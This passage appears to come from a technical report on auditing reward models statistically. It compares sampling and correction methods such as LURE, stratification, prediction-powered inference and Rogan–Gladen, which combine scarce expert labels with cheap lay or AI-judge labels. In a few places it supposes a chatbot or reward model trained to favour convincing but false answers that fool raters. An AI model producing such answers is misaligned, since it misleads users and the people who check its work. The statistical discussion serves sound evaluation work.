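Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to add randomness to a ranking. The auditor can turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher-scoring pairs a higher chance of being picked but gives every pair some chance. Or the auditor can take the top-ranked pair in most draws and pick a pair uniformly at random in the rest, say 10%. This second method is unbiased but wastes most of the labels. The top-ranked pair is almost certain to be chosen, so its label has a weight near zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on about 20 of the 200 labels. The standard error in the medical pool would be about 10 points, compared with 2.8 for uniform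 sampling.

The auditor also has to record each item's selection probability at the time of the draw. In a sequential design, this probability depends on the verdicts so far and on the current version of any model that predicts errors, so it may be impossible to reconstruct later. An auditor can estimate lost probabilities from the data, but the accuracy of the correction then depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

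Missing verdicts change the inclusion probabilities too. If doctors skip 10% of pairs at random, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate falls to 18% on average, because it counts the reward model as correct on every skipped pair. The Hájek estimate still averages about 20%. If doctors skip 30% of the pairs on which the reward model is wrong and none of the others, the Hájek estimate also falls, to about 15% on average. The auditor cannot detect this from the returned verdicts, so it is better to ask a second doctor about each skipped pair.

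### A minimum chance for every pair

Very small sampling probabilities are allowed but risky. Suppose a pair has a fiftieth of the chance of being drawn that it would have under uniform sampling. If it enters a sample of 200 and the reward model is wrong on it, that one verdict adds 25 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

The usual safeguard is to mix in some uniform draws. If q is the chance from the targeting rule and ε is the uniform share, the new chance is

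(1 − ε) × q + ε / (number of pairs left).

With ε = 0.1, every pair is at least a tenth as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed 10 and no single error can add more than 5 points. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance that is inversely proportional to the minimum chance of drawing a pair.

The drawback is that fewer labels go where the auditor expects to learn most. The table shows this drawback for two designs, each with 200 labels and fixed counts in the two groups. The poor design is the 160/40 split in the medical pool, and the good design is the 110/90 Neyman allocation for a pool where the reward model is wrong on only 1% of agreed pairs.

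| Share of labels drawn uniformly | Interval, poor design | Interval, good design |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | ±7.6 points | ±2.5 points |
| 10% | ±6.7 points | ±2.5 points |
| 25% | ±5.9 points | ±2.5 points |
| 50% | ±5.1 points | ±2.6 points |
| 100% | ±4.8 points | ±3.3 points |

Drawing a quarter of the labels uniformly improves the estimate a lot when the targeting is wrong and worsens it very little when the targeting is right. The loss would be larger if the auditor could predict very accurately which individual pairs the reward model gets wrong, but such an auditor would have little need for the doctors' labels.

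### When a biased estimate is more accurate

Some researchers object that requiring an estimate to be unbiased can increase its overall error. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so a slightly biased estimate with a small variance can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one that varies widely.

In the medical example, an auditor could use all 200 labels on disputed pairs and count every agreed pair as correct. The resulting bias is small enough to give a lower mean squared error than the best stratified design only if the reward model is wrong on fewer than about 1.5% of the agreed pairs, and in this example it is wrong on 10% of them.

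*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) makes the best case for accepting bias. The method trains a second model to predict the error on every item in the pool and reports the average prediction. Expert labels improve the second model but do not enter the estimate directly. In tests on three image classifiers, with pools of 2,000 images and up to 50 labels, the method was much more accurate than LURE and uniform sampling. The team did not update the second model with the new labels in these tests because it had already learned so much from the original training data.

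The weights can also make LURE do badly. An early draw keeps its weight even if the auditor later learns that the probabilities were poor. If an expert mislabels a pair that had a low chance of being drawn, the mistake gets a large weight in the estimate. In a test on handwritten digits, LURE's error occasionally spiked for reasons like these. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that uniform sampling beat LURE on two image datasets, probably because the model that set the probabilities predicted the errors poorly.

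In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) found that LURE removed the bias from their estimates but did not improve the neural networks they trained with it. They suggest that the added variance cancelled the benefit. Training is a different task from auditing, though. Farquhar and colleagues also saw no benefit when training neural networks, but they still recommend LURE for evaluating a finished model.

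The case for a biased estimate is weaker for reward models than for image classifiers. On those three datasets, Kossen and colleagues tested classifiers on images like the ones in their training data. When they removed every 7 from the training digits and did not retrain the second model on new labels, both their method and LURE performed poorly. A similar shift occurs for a reward model whenever the chatbot changes, and an AI judge used as the second model may share the lay raters' mistakes. In tests by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, the biased method was sometimes the most accurate with very few labels but lost its lead as labels were added. It also has no valid interval unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the second model. A developer could reasonably use it to choose which of several reward models to examine first, but an error rate that others will rely on should come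 from a sample drawn with known probabilities, and from a uniform sample if the targeting is doubtful.

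## Prediction-powered inference: correcting cheap labels with expert labels

Stratified sampling uses the 10,000 lay labels to decide which pairs the doctors read. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses them to estimate the reward model's error rate. The auditor first calculates the error rate as if every lay label were right, then uses the doctors' verdicts on a random sample to estimate how far off that figure is, and corrects it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. In an audit, the expert labels are the measurements and the lay labels are the predictions.

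### The estimator and why it is unbiased

As before, eᵢ is 1 if the doctors find the reward model wrong on pair i and 0 otherwise. Let dᵢ be 1 if the reward model disagrees with the lay label on that pair and 0 if it agrees. If lay labels were always right, e and d would be equal on every pair. The PPI estimate is

estimate = (average of d over the pool) + (average of e − d over the expert sample).

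The first term is the error rate computed from the lay labels, which is 20% in the medical pool. The second term, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues call the *rectifier*, corrects for the lay raters' mistakes.

| Pair | e − d | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed, reward model wrong | 0 | 12% |
| Disputed, reward model right | −1 | 8% |
| Agreed, both wrong | +1 | 8% |
| Agreed, both right | 0 | 72% |

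A value of −1 removes an apparent error that was really the lay rater's mistake, and a value of +1 adds an error that the lay rater missed.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the lay labels are. Over repeated audits, the average of d in a uniform sample matches its average in the pool, so the two cancel and leave the average of e, which is the true error rate. For the reward model that copies the lay raters' mistakes, the error rate based on lay labels is 5%, and the rectifier adds 15 points on average, bringing the estimate to 20%. If the lay raters had flipped coins, the error rate based on their labels would be about 50%, and the rectifier would average −30 points.

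The argument requires a random expert sample. If someone picks suspicious-looking pairs for the doctors, the average gap in the sample no longer matches the average gap in the pool. When pairs have unequal but known chances of being sampled, the auditor weights each gap by one over that pair's chance. The cheap labels must also be produced without using the expert labels in the sample. If an auditor rewrites an AI judge's instructions until the judge matches the doctors on these 200 pairs, the gap on those pairs will be smaller than the gap on the rest.

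### How much weight to give the cheap labels

The pool average of d is known exactly, so all the uncertainty comes from the rectifier. In the medical pool, e − d has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, the same as the variance of e alone. The interval is therefore ±5.5 points, as wide as if the auditor had ignored the lay labels. For the copying reward model, it is slightly wider, at ±5.8 points.

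Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a *tuning weight*, λ, that sets how far the estimate relies on the cheap labels:

estimate = (sample average of e) + λ × (pool average of d − sample average of d).

With λ = 0 the auditor uses the expert labels alone, and with λ = 1 this is the original PPI estimate. The difference in brackets averages zero over repeated audits, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. Its variance is

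variance = (Var(e) − 2λ Cov(e, d) + λ² Var(d)) / n.

The covariance, Cov(e, d), measures how much e and d rise and fall together. Here it is the share of pairs on which both are 1, minus the product of their averages, or 0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.08. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(e, d) / Var(d) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5,

where it is (0.16 − 0.08 + 0.04)/200 = 0.12/200. That gives an interval of ±4.8 points.

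The PPI++ formula gives λ = 0.49 instead of 0.5 because it compares the sample with the 9,800 unlabelled pairs rather than with the whole pool. The difference in brackets is then about 2% larger, so a λ that is 2% smaller gives the same estimate.

| λ | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 (expert labels alone) | ±5.5 points |
| 0.25 | ±5.0 points |
| 0.5 | ±4.8 points |
| 0.75 | ±5.0 points |
| 1 (original PPI) | ±5.5 points |
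| 2 | ±9.6 points |

The best λ must be above 0.5 for the original PPI estimate to have lower variance than an estimate from expert labels alone. At the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between e and d, here 0.5², or 25%. This correlation also limits how many expert labels the cheap ones can replace.

In practice, an auditor has to estimate λ from the expert labels. With 200 labels from the medical pool, the estimate would usually fall between 0.34 and 0.66, and at either end of that range the variance is only about 3% above its minimum. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that tuning is "essentially never worse" than either λ = 0 or λ = 1, but their proof is for large samples. With few labels or a weak judge, noise in the estimate of λ can cancel the gain from tuning.

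### Correcting one unlucky sample

Suppose a uniform sample of 200 pairs includes 48 disputed pairs instead of the expected 40. The doctors find the reward model wrong on 29 of the 48 and on 15 of the other 152, or 44 in total. The expert labels alone give an error rate of 22%.

The auditor can see that 24% of the sampled pairs are disputed, compared with 20% of the pool. The tuned estimate allows for this:

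22% + 0.5 × (20% − 24%) = 20%.

Setting λ = 1 would lower the estimate to 18%, which is too large a correction because replacing an agreed pair with a disputed one adds only half an error on average.

The correction does not improve the estimate for every sample. If the doctors had found only 40 errors in the same 200 pairs, the expert labels alone would have given 20%, and PPI would have made the estimate worse by lowering it to 18%. PPI can adjust for an unusual number of disputed pairs in the sample, but not for an unusual number of errors among those pairs.

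### Why tuned PPI matches stratification

The best λ in the medical pool, 0.5, is also the difference between the error rates on disputed and agreed pairs, 60% − 10%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this holds for any binary cheap label, apart from the small factor that turns 0.5 into 0.49. If the auditor sets λ to the difference observed in the sample, the PPI estimate for the unlucky sample can be rewritten as

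0.2 × 29/48 + 0.8 × 15/152 = 20.0%.

This is the stratified estimate, applied to a sample that the auditor did not stratify in advance. Survey statisticians call it *post-stratification*. In large samples it has the same variance as stratified sampling with proportional allocation, which also gave ±4.8 points. Fixing the counts at 40 and 160 beforehand reduces the variance by less than 1% at 200 labels. Chen and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no standard estimator based on one binary cheap label has a lower variance in large samples.

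The auditor therefore cannot add the two gains. Within a stratum of disputed pairs, d is always 1, so the sample and pool averages are equal and the correction is zero. The choice between the methods depends mostly on timing. Stratification requires the cheap labels before the doctors start work. PPI can also use cheap labels that arrive later, so an auditor who gets a better AI judge next month can combine its labels with the old expert labels, as long as the pool has not changed.

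Graded scores carry more information than yes-or-no labels, but stratification and PPI still largely use the same information. Liu, Zou and colleagues measured this overlap on their three sets of preference data, with human labels for a quarter of each pool. Without score strata, a fitted linear correction reduced the mean squared error by 5% to 38%. With ten strata, even the best λ for each stratum, calculated from the complete set of human labels, would have reduced it by only another 1.0% to 3.5%. When the team estimated a separate λ for each stratum from the sampled labels, the error rose by 3% to 9%, because each estimate used so few labels. Using one λ for all strata raised it by at most 1%.

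Using a single λ also assumes that the expected expert verdict rises linearly with the judge's score. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge whose ratings of 1 and 2 matched the true average quality, while items rated 3 had a true average set anywhere from 3 to 9. All the corrected estimates had valid intervals. But as the average at the top rating rose above 3, tuned PPI gave wider intervals than a method that estimated the average quality at each rating separately.

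Several judges can add more than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI judge also compares every medical pair:

| Who disagrees with the reward model | Pairs | Reward model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lay rater and AI judge | 1,200 | 960 (80%) |
| Lay rater only | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| AI judge only | 1,000 | 450 (45%) |
| Neither | 7,000 | 350 (5%) |

Using all four groups narrows the interval from ±4.8 to ±4.2 points. Much of the gain comes from the 450 errors in the third row, which the lay raters missed. An AI judge that repeated the lay raters' choices would add nothing. Each further judge doubles the number of groups, and five judges would make 32 groups for 200 expert labels. A simpler option is then to count how many judges disagree with the reward model and use that count as a graded score. With the two judges here, the count gives an interval of ±4.3 points, compared with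 ±4.2 for the four groups.

### Older estimators with the same structure

Survey statisticians used this kind of correction long before machine learning. Suppose an agency knows the acreage of every farm but can visit only a few hundred. If the visited farms are larger than average, the agency lowers its estimate of the average harvest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of an average is the *difference estimator* from survey sampling, and that it is closely related to the *regression estimator*, in which the strength of the adjustment is fitted to the data, as λ is. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes λ as moving between the classical estimate and the difference estimate.

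Researchers studying missing data developed a similar formula, *augmented inverse-probability weighting*, which fills in missing outcomes with predictions and corrects them using the observed outcomes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that, for a random sample, this method corresponds to a fixed λ just below 1. In the medical example, λ would be 0.98, so the interval would be almost as wide as with expert labels alone.

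PPI extends the idea beyond averages to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients, and it doesn't require knowing how the predictions were made. An error rate is an average, so an auditor could get the same result with a standard method from a survey-sampling textbook. The newer work is still useful for its software and for its tests on AI judges.

### A separate weight for each stratum

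One λ for the whole pool can be a poor compromise if the lay raters are reliable on some topics and not on others. Suppose the medical pool divides into two equal halves:

| | Disputed pairs: reward model wrong | Agreed pairs: reward model wrong | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 4,000 | 0.875 |
| Specialist questions | 300 of 1,000 | 700 of 4,000 | 0.125 |

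The reward model's error rate is 20% in both the everyday and specialist halves, so stratifying by topic alone would gain nothing. But the reward model's disagreement with a lay rater is strong evidence of an error on everyday questions and only weak evidence on specialist ones, so using a separate λ for each half narrows the interval from ±4.8 to ±4.3 points.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They proved that, in large samples with proportional allocation, its variance is never higher than that of tuned PPI without strata. They also showed that the best way to divide the expert labels is Neyman allocation based on the standard deviation of e − λd, the part of the errors that the cheap labels leave unexplained. In the example, this allocation assigns 66 labels to everyday questions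 and 134 to specialist ones, and the resulting interval is ±4.1 points.

The team tested the method on three datasets, using ten strata based on an automatic rater's scores. On Seahorse, they estimated how often the source document fully supported a language model's summary. With 300 human ratings, stratified PPI gave an interval about as narrow as 600 human ratings would have given alone. On AttributedQA, where people judge whether a cited source supports an answer, tuned PPI narrowed the interval by about 20% compared with human ratings alone, and stratified PPI narrowed it by up to 30%. For estimating the share of spiral galaxies from telescope images, the corresponding reductions were 25% and 35%.

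These comparisons did not include stratified sampling without the correction, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues' results on all 19 AttributedQA systems suggest that most of it comes from stratifying. Ten strata with no correction roughly halved the mean squared error for most systems, and the best linear correction would have reduced it by only another 1.5% to 5.3%. A separate λ is most useful when the auditor stratifies by something other than the cheap labels, such as topic.

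### AutoEval: testing PPI on model evaluations

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024) applied PPI to three kinds of model evaluation. For each, they randomly split a fully labelled dataset 250 times, hid most of the human or experimental labels, and measured how much the predictions increased the effective sample size.

One test estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet. It averaged each classifier's confidence in its answers over all the images, then corrected that average with a few true labels. This raised the effective sample size by about 50%. An auditor could try the same with a reward model, using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each score margin into the model's estimated probability of being right. If the model assigns high probabilities to its mistakes, the estimate stays unbiased but the gain shrinks.

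A second test ranked seven models that predict how mutations affect a protein, using another model's predictions as cheap labels. Tuned PPI again raised the effective sample size by about 50%, while PPI with λ = 1 did worse than using the experimental measurements alone. When other models supplied the cheap labels, even a mediocre one raised the effective sample size by 10%. When the predictions were unrelated to the truth, λ fell to zero and the estimate used only the experimental measurements.

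The test closest to an audit of a reward model used 3,355 pairs of answers from six language models, each judged by people and by GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's judgments raised the effective sample size for estimating the six models' Bradley–Terry scores by 20% to 25%. At that rate, 200 expert labels would be equivalent to 240 to 250, slightly fewer than the 267 in the medical example. Random splitting guaranteed that the labelled pairs were representative, which Boyeau and colleagues list as a requirement of the method.

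### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists often estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a standard correction for the test's errors in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for AI judges. In the medical example, the disease is an error by the reward model, and a positive test is a disagreement with the lay label. The sensitivity is 60%, because the lay raters disagree with 1,200 of the reward model's 2,000 errors. The specificity is 90%, because they agree with 7,200 of its 8,000 correct choices.

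If the true error rate is θ, the share of disputed pairs is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1/0.5 = 20%.

The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. The auditor estimates the sensitivity and specificity from the expert sample, and errors in them have a larger effect on the corrected estimate when J is small.

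With 200 uniform labels from the medical pool, the correction gives an interval of ±9.6 points, much wider than the ±5.5 from expert labels alone. For the unlucky sample, it gives an estimate of 14.6%. The correction has the form of a PPI estimate with λ = 1/J, which is about 2 here, while the best value is 0.5. It is less precise because it uses the doctors' verdicts only to measure the lay raters' accuracy, although a random sample of those verdicts can also be used to estimate the error rate directly. With a large pool, the correction is more precise than expert labels alone only if the correlation between e and d is above about 0.71.

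Chen and colleagues proved that the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher variance than even the original PPI estimate in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each trial, they revealed 10% of the votes and estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to a rival. For some combinations of judge and rival, the 90% intervals computed by treating the judge's verdicts as correct never contained the true rate.

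| Method | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 27 to 30 points |
| Original PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. The standard formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points using only the 41 to 49 revealed votes, so even tuned PPI brought no gain here. Both judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

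### When the expert labels come from another pool

The Rogan–Gladen correction has the advantage that the expert sample need not have the same error rate as the pool. Suppose the 200 labels come from an older pool on which the reward model was wrong 40% of the time, and the lay raters' sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The lay raters dispute 30% of the pairs in that sample. Tuned PPI lowers the estimate from 40% to only about 34%, whereas Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate of 20%.

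*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this kind of shift. As the share of correct answers in the labelled sample moved away from the share in the test data, Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method, which learns what expert verdict to expect at each judge score, was off by up to 14 points. This method differs from PPI but also needs a labelled sample that represents the test data.

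If the judge's accuracy changes as well, Rogan–Gladen fails too. Suppose training teaches the chatbot to write wrong answers that sound convincing to patients. The reward model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, but the lay raters now dispute only 40% of its errors, so the share of disputed pairs falls from 20% to 19%. With 200 labels from the old pool, Rogan–Gladen gives 18% and tuned PPI gives 19.5%. Both estimates are slightly below the old error rate of 20%, although the true rate is now 30%. Expert labels on a random sample of the new pool would remove the bias in PPI and give Rogan–Gladen the current sensitivity and specificity.

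The same danger arises when an auditor measures the lay raters' accuracy on one reward model and applies it to another. The copying reward model disagrees with the lay labels on only 5% of pairs. With the 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity measured on the original reward model, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the copying model's error rate is −10%. The lay raters dispute only 12.5% of the copying model's errors, rather than 60%, because it makes the same mistakes as they do.

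Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a less obvious case in real data. Two AI judges graded exam answers from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy on biology was 4.8 points higher, but one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
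|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts taken as correct | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared accuracy | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate accuracy for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong estimate worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Tuned PPI gave the correct direction but too large a lead. Across both judges and two label budgets, three of tuned PPI's four biology intervals missed the true value. These intervals seem to come from the same split of the questions, so one unlucky draw may explain all three misses.

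Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason not to share the correction, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the data were consistent with no difference in J. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero, while tuned PPI was within about a point of the true value.

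Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between the two approaches in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. If an auditor of the medical pool knew the lay raters' sensitivity and specificity exactly, the paper's variance formula would give an interval of about ±1.5 points. But an auditor who assumed a specificity of 93% when it was really 90% would get an estimate about 4.4 points too high, and more lay labels would not correct this error. The paper's method therefore limits both rates to plausible ranges calculated from the expert labels, then finds the error rate that best fits all the data. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI, and a version with strata reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. The largest gains came with the fewest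 labels. However, the method is slightly biased, and the theory behind it does not yet cover ranges estimated from the same expert labels. Tuned PPI or proportional stratification is safer for an auditor who can draw a random sample from the current pool.

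## How many expert labels cheap labels can save

The 10,000 lay labels in the medical example are worth at most 67 extra expert labels, and collecting more lay labels would not raise that number. The limit depends on how strongly a lay label's disagreement with the reward model correlates with the doctor finding the model wrong on the same pair.

### The ceiling

Let ρ be the correlation between those two facts. (It is the same if both are counted as "right" instead of "wrong".) With the best tuning weight, PPI multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so n expert labels do the work of at most

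n / (1 − ρ²).

In the medical pool ρ is 0.5 and ρ² is 0.25, so 200 expert labels combined with the lay labels give at most the precision of 200/0.75 ≈ 267 expert labels alone. ρ² is also the largest share of expert labels the auditor can save, since 150 combined with the lay labels can at best match the precision of 200 alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes ranking automatic metrics for machine translation by this share. For comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their automatic scores.

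| ρ² | 200 expert labels do the work of | 95% interval at a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 0.25 | 267 | ±4.8 points |
| 0.5 | 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 0.75 | 800 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | ±1.8 points |

Large savings require a very high correlation. Cheap labels predict only part of the variation in the doctors' verdicts, and the rest stays uncertain however many cheap labels there are. The ceiling is slightly lower if the pool is itself a sample from a larger population that the auditor cares about. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula for a pool of N pairs:

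n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

With 200 expert labels and a pool of only 1,000 pairs, the lay labels would raise the effective number to 250 instead of 267.

### A judge no better than the model it checks

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves an upper bound on ρ². Suppose a model is right on a share b of items, and a judge's verdict on the model matches the expert's on a share a. If a is at least 50% but no higher than b, then ρ² is at most one half. The cheap labels can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision.

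In a pairwise audit, a is the accuracy of the cheap labels. Each pair has only two responses, so the lay rater and the doctor agree on whether the reward model is right if and only if they choose the same response. In the medical pool, a is 84% and b is 80%.

With two responses per pair, the limit also has a short explanation. As in a comparison of two reward models, only the disputed pairs affect the difference between the two error rates. So if the lay labels are wrong at least as often as the reward model overall, they must be wrong on at least half of the disputed pairs, and a dispute is at best a coin flip as evidence of a reward model error. The best remaining case is one where the reward model is never wrong on agreed pairs. If D is the share of pairs in dispute, then

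ρ² = (1 − D) / (2 − D),

which approaches one half only as D approaches zero. Reaching a factor of two therefore takes a reward model and a judge that are both almost always right and never make the same mistake. If each is wrong on 20% of pairs and they share no mistakes, D is 40%, ρ² is 0.375, and 200 labels do the work of 320.

The medical lay raters are slightly more accurate than the reward model, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but an extended version does. If the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, where ε is at most 1, the limit on the factor becomes 2/ε. The lay raters are wrong on 16% of the pairs and the reward model on 20%, so ε is 0.8 and the limit is 2.5. The actual factor is only 1.33, largely because both are wrong on the same 8% of the pairs. If their mistakes were independent, 200 expert labels combined with the lay labels would give as precise an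 estimate as about 310 expert labels alone.

### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which cheap labels could reduce the number of expert labels needed, using language models available in 2024. The judges GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and their answers served as the cheap labels. The factor exceeded two only when the model under evaluation was Llama 2 7B, which is far weaker than the judges. It was often well below two, and it stayed below two even in some cases the theorem doesn't cover, such as when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B.

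On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots in which experts choose between two answers to the same request, GPT-4's choices served as cheap labels for estimating how often each of six chatbots won. They nearly doubled the effective number of expert labels for some chatbots, but never fully doubled it. These figures assume unlimited cheap labels and a perfectly chosen λ, so an evaluator with a few hundred labels would save less. In the earlier PPI studies that Dorner and colleagues review, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50%.

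### Ways around the limit

The theorem assumes yes-or-no cheap labels, but graded scores carry more information. When Llama 3.1 405B judged MMLU answers by the probability it assigned to each, the saving was larger than with yes-or-no labels for every model tested. It stayed below a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to graded scores only for PPI, while the yes-or-no limit covers every unbiased estimator that treats the judge as a black box.

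A black-box estimator uses only the two verdicts on each item. An auditor who also uses the item's topic, or a second judge, can do better. In the medical pool, a separate λ for everyday and specialist questions would make 200 labels worth about 330, and adding the AI judge would make them worth about 340. It seems uncommon for a weak judge to be strong on particular topics. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, GPT-4 never reduced the number of expert labels needed by more than a factor of two when it judged either of two stronger models, and even the stronger Claude did so on only six subjects when it judged GPT-4.

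The theorem matters most for tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, a judge can be more accurate than the model it evaluates. This exception is of little use in auditing reward models, because a reward model is itself a judge, and the AI judge is given the same two responses and the same question.

The auditor can still use a better judge, such as a much larger model or one with access to a reference answer. In the legal benchmark by Huang and colleagues, the best general-purpose model was wrong on about 13% of pairs, and the fine-tuned reward models were wrong on 22% to 37%. With that general-purpose model as the judge, the limit 2/ε would be between 3.4 and 5.7. But if the judge's mistakes were independent of the reward model's, the factor would be only 1.8 to 2.1, and shared mistakes would reduce it further.

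### Lay labels and a reward model trained on them

Shared mistakes are the main reason why lay labels are a weak aid in auditing a reward model trained on lay labels. The reward model that copies the lay raters' mistakes has a 20% error rate and is wrong on half of the 5% of pairs where it disagrees with them, or 2.5% of the pool. The covariance is therefore 0.025 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.015, and

ρ² = 0.015² / (0.16 × 0.0475) ≈ 0.03.

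The 10,000 lay labels save about 3% of the expert labels, so 200 do the work of 206. Lay labels with exactly the same accuracy would be far more useful if the reward model made different mistakes:

| Pairs on which both are wrong | ρ² | 200 expert labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 | 320 |
| 4% (independent mistakes) | 0.26 | 272 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 233 |
| 17.5% (the copying reward model) | 0.03 | 206 |

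In every row, the reward model and the lay labels are each wrong on 20% of pairs. So an auditor who knows only that lay raters agree with doctors 80% of the time cannot tell whether the lay labels are worth using. Dorner and colleagues prove a more general version: for any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, there are cases in which the cheap labels save no expert labels.

Ordinary training could produce such a case. Suppose persuasive but false answers fool the lay raters on 20% of pairs, and the raters also click the wrong button on a random 5% of pairs. These slips tend to cancel out over a large training set, so the reward model learns to prefer the persuasive false answers but doesn't learn the slips. It then disagrees with a lay label exactly when the rater slipped. It is wrong on 20% of those pairs, the same as everywhere else, so a disagreement doesn't make an error more or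 less likely. The lay labels are right on 77% of pairs, but they don't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

A reward model may also be right wherever its raters are right and on some other pairs too. Every disagreement is then the rater's mistake, so agreement with the rater is negatively correlated with the reward model being right. PPI can use this correlation, but Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 1/9. For raters who are right 84% of the time, the same formula gives a ρ² of less than 0.01.

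### Which judges make different mistakes

Cheap labels can save many expert labels only if their source has different weaknesses from the people who labelled the training data. For medical answers, the source could be a drug-interaction database, medical students, or an AI judge. A new group of lay raters would probably help little, because the same answers would fool them. Most of the published evidence is about AI judges, and much of it is discouraging.

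*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. An AI judge built on the same base model as the reward model is therefore a poor choice.

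Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem on response pairs, which are closer to an audit. They used five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with two kinds of prompt, making ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For k judges with average correlation r, the number of independent judges with the same amount of information is

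k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open-weight model was only 0.07.

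That last figure is encouraging for an auditor with a small reward model and access to a frontier judge. Suppose the reward model is right on 66% of pairs, as the small judges were when they compared the two responses directly, and the frontier judge is right on 89%, the average for the six tested. With an error correlation of 0.07, ρ² would be about 0.57, and 200 expert labels combined with the judge's labels would give the same precision as about 470 expert labels alone. If the reward model were as accurate as the three frontier judges, and its errors overlapped with theirs as much as theirs do with each other's, the equivalent would be about 240.

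It would also be about 240 on harder material. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the three frontier judges were right only 71% of the time and the small ones 65%, so there is little to gain even if their mistakes are independent. All these judges were language models following a prompt. A reward model trained on crowd preferences could share errors with an AI judge that also favors the crowd's choices, as Jha's three judges did on MultiPref.

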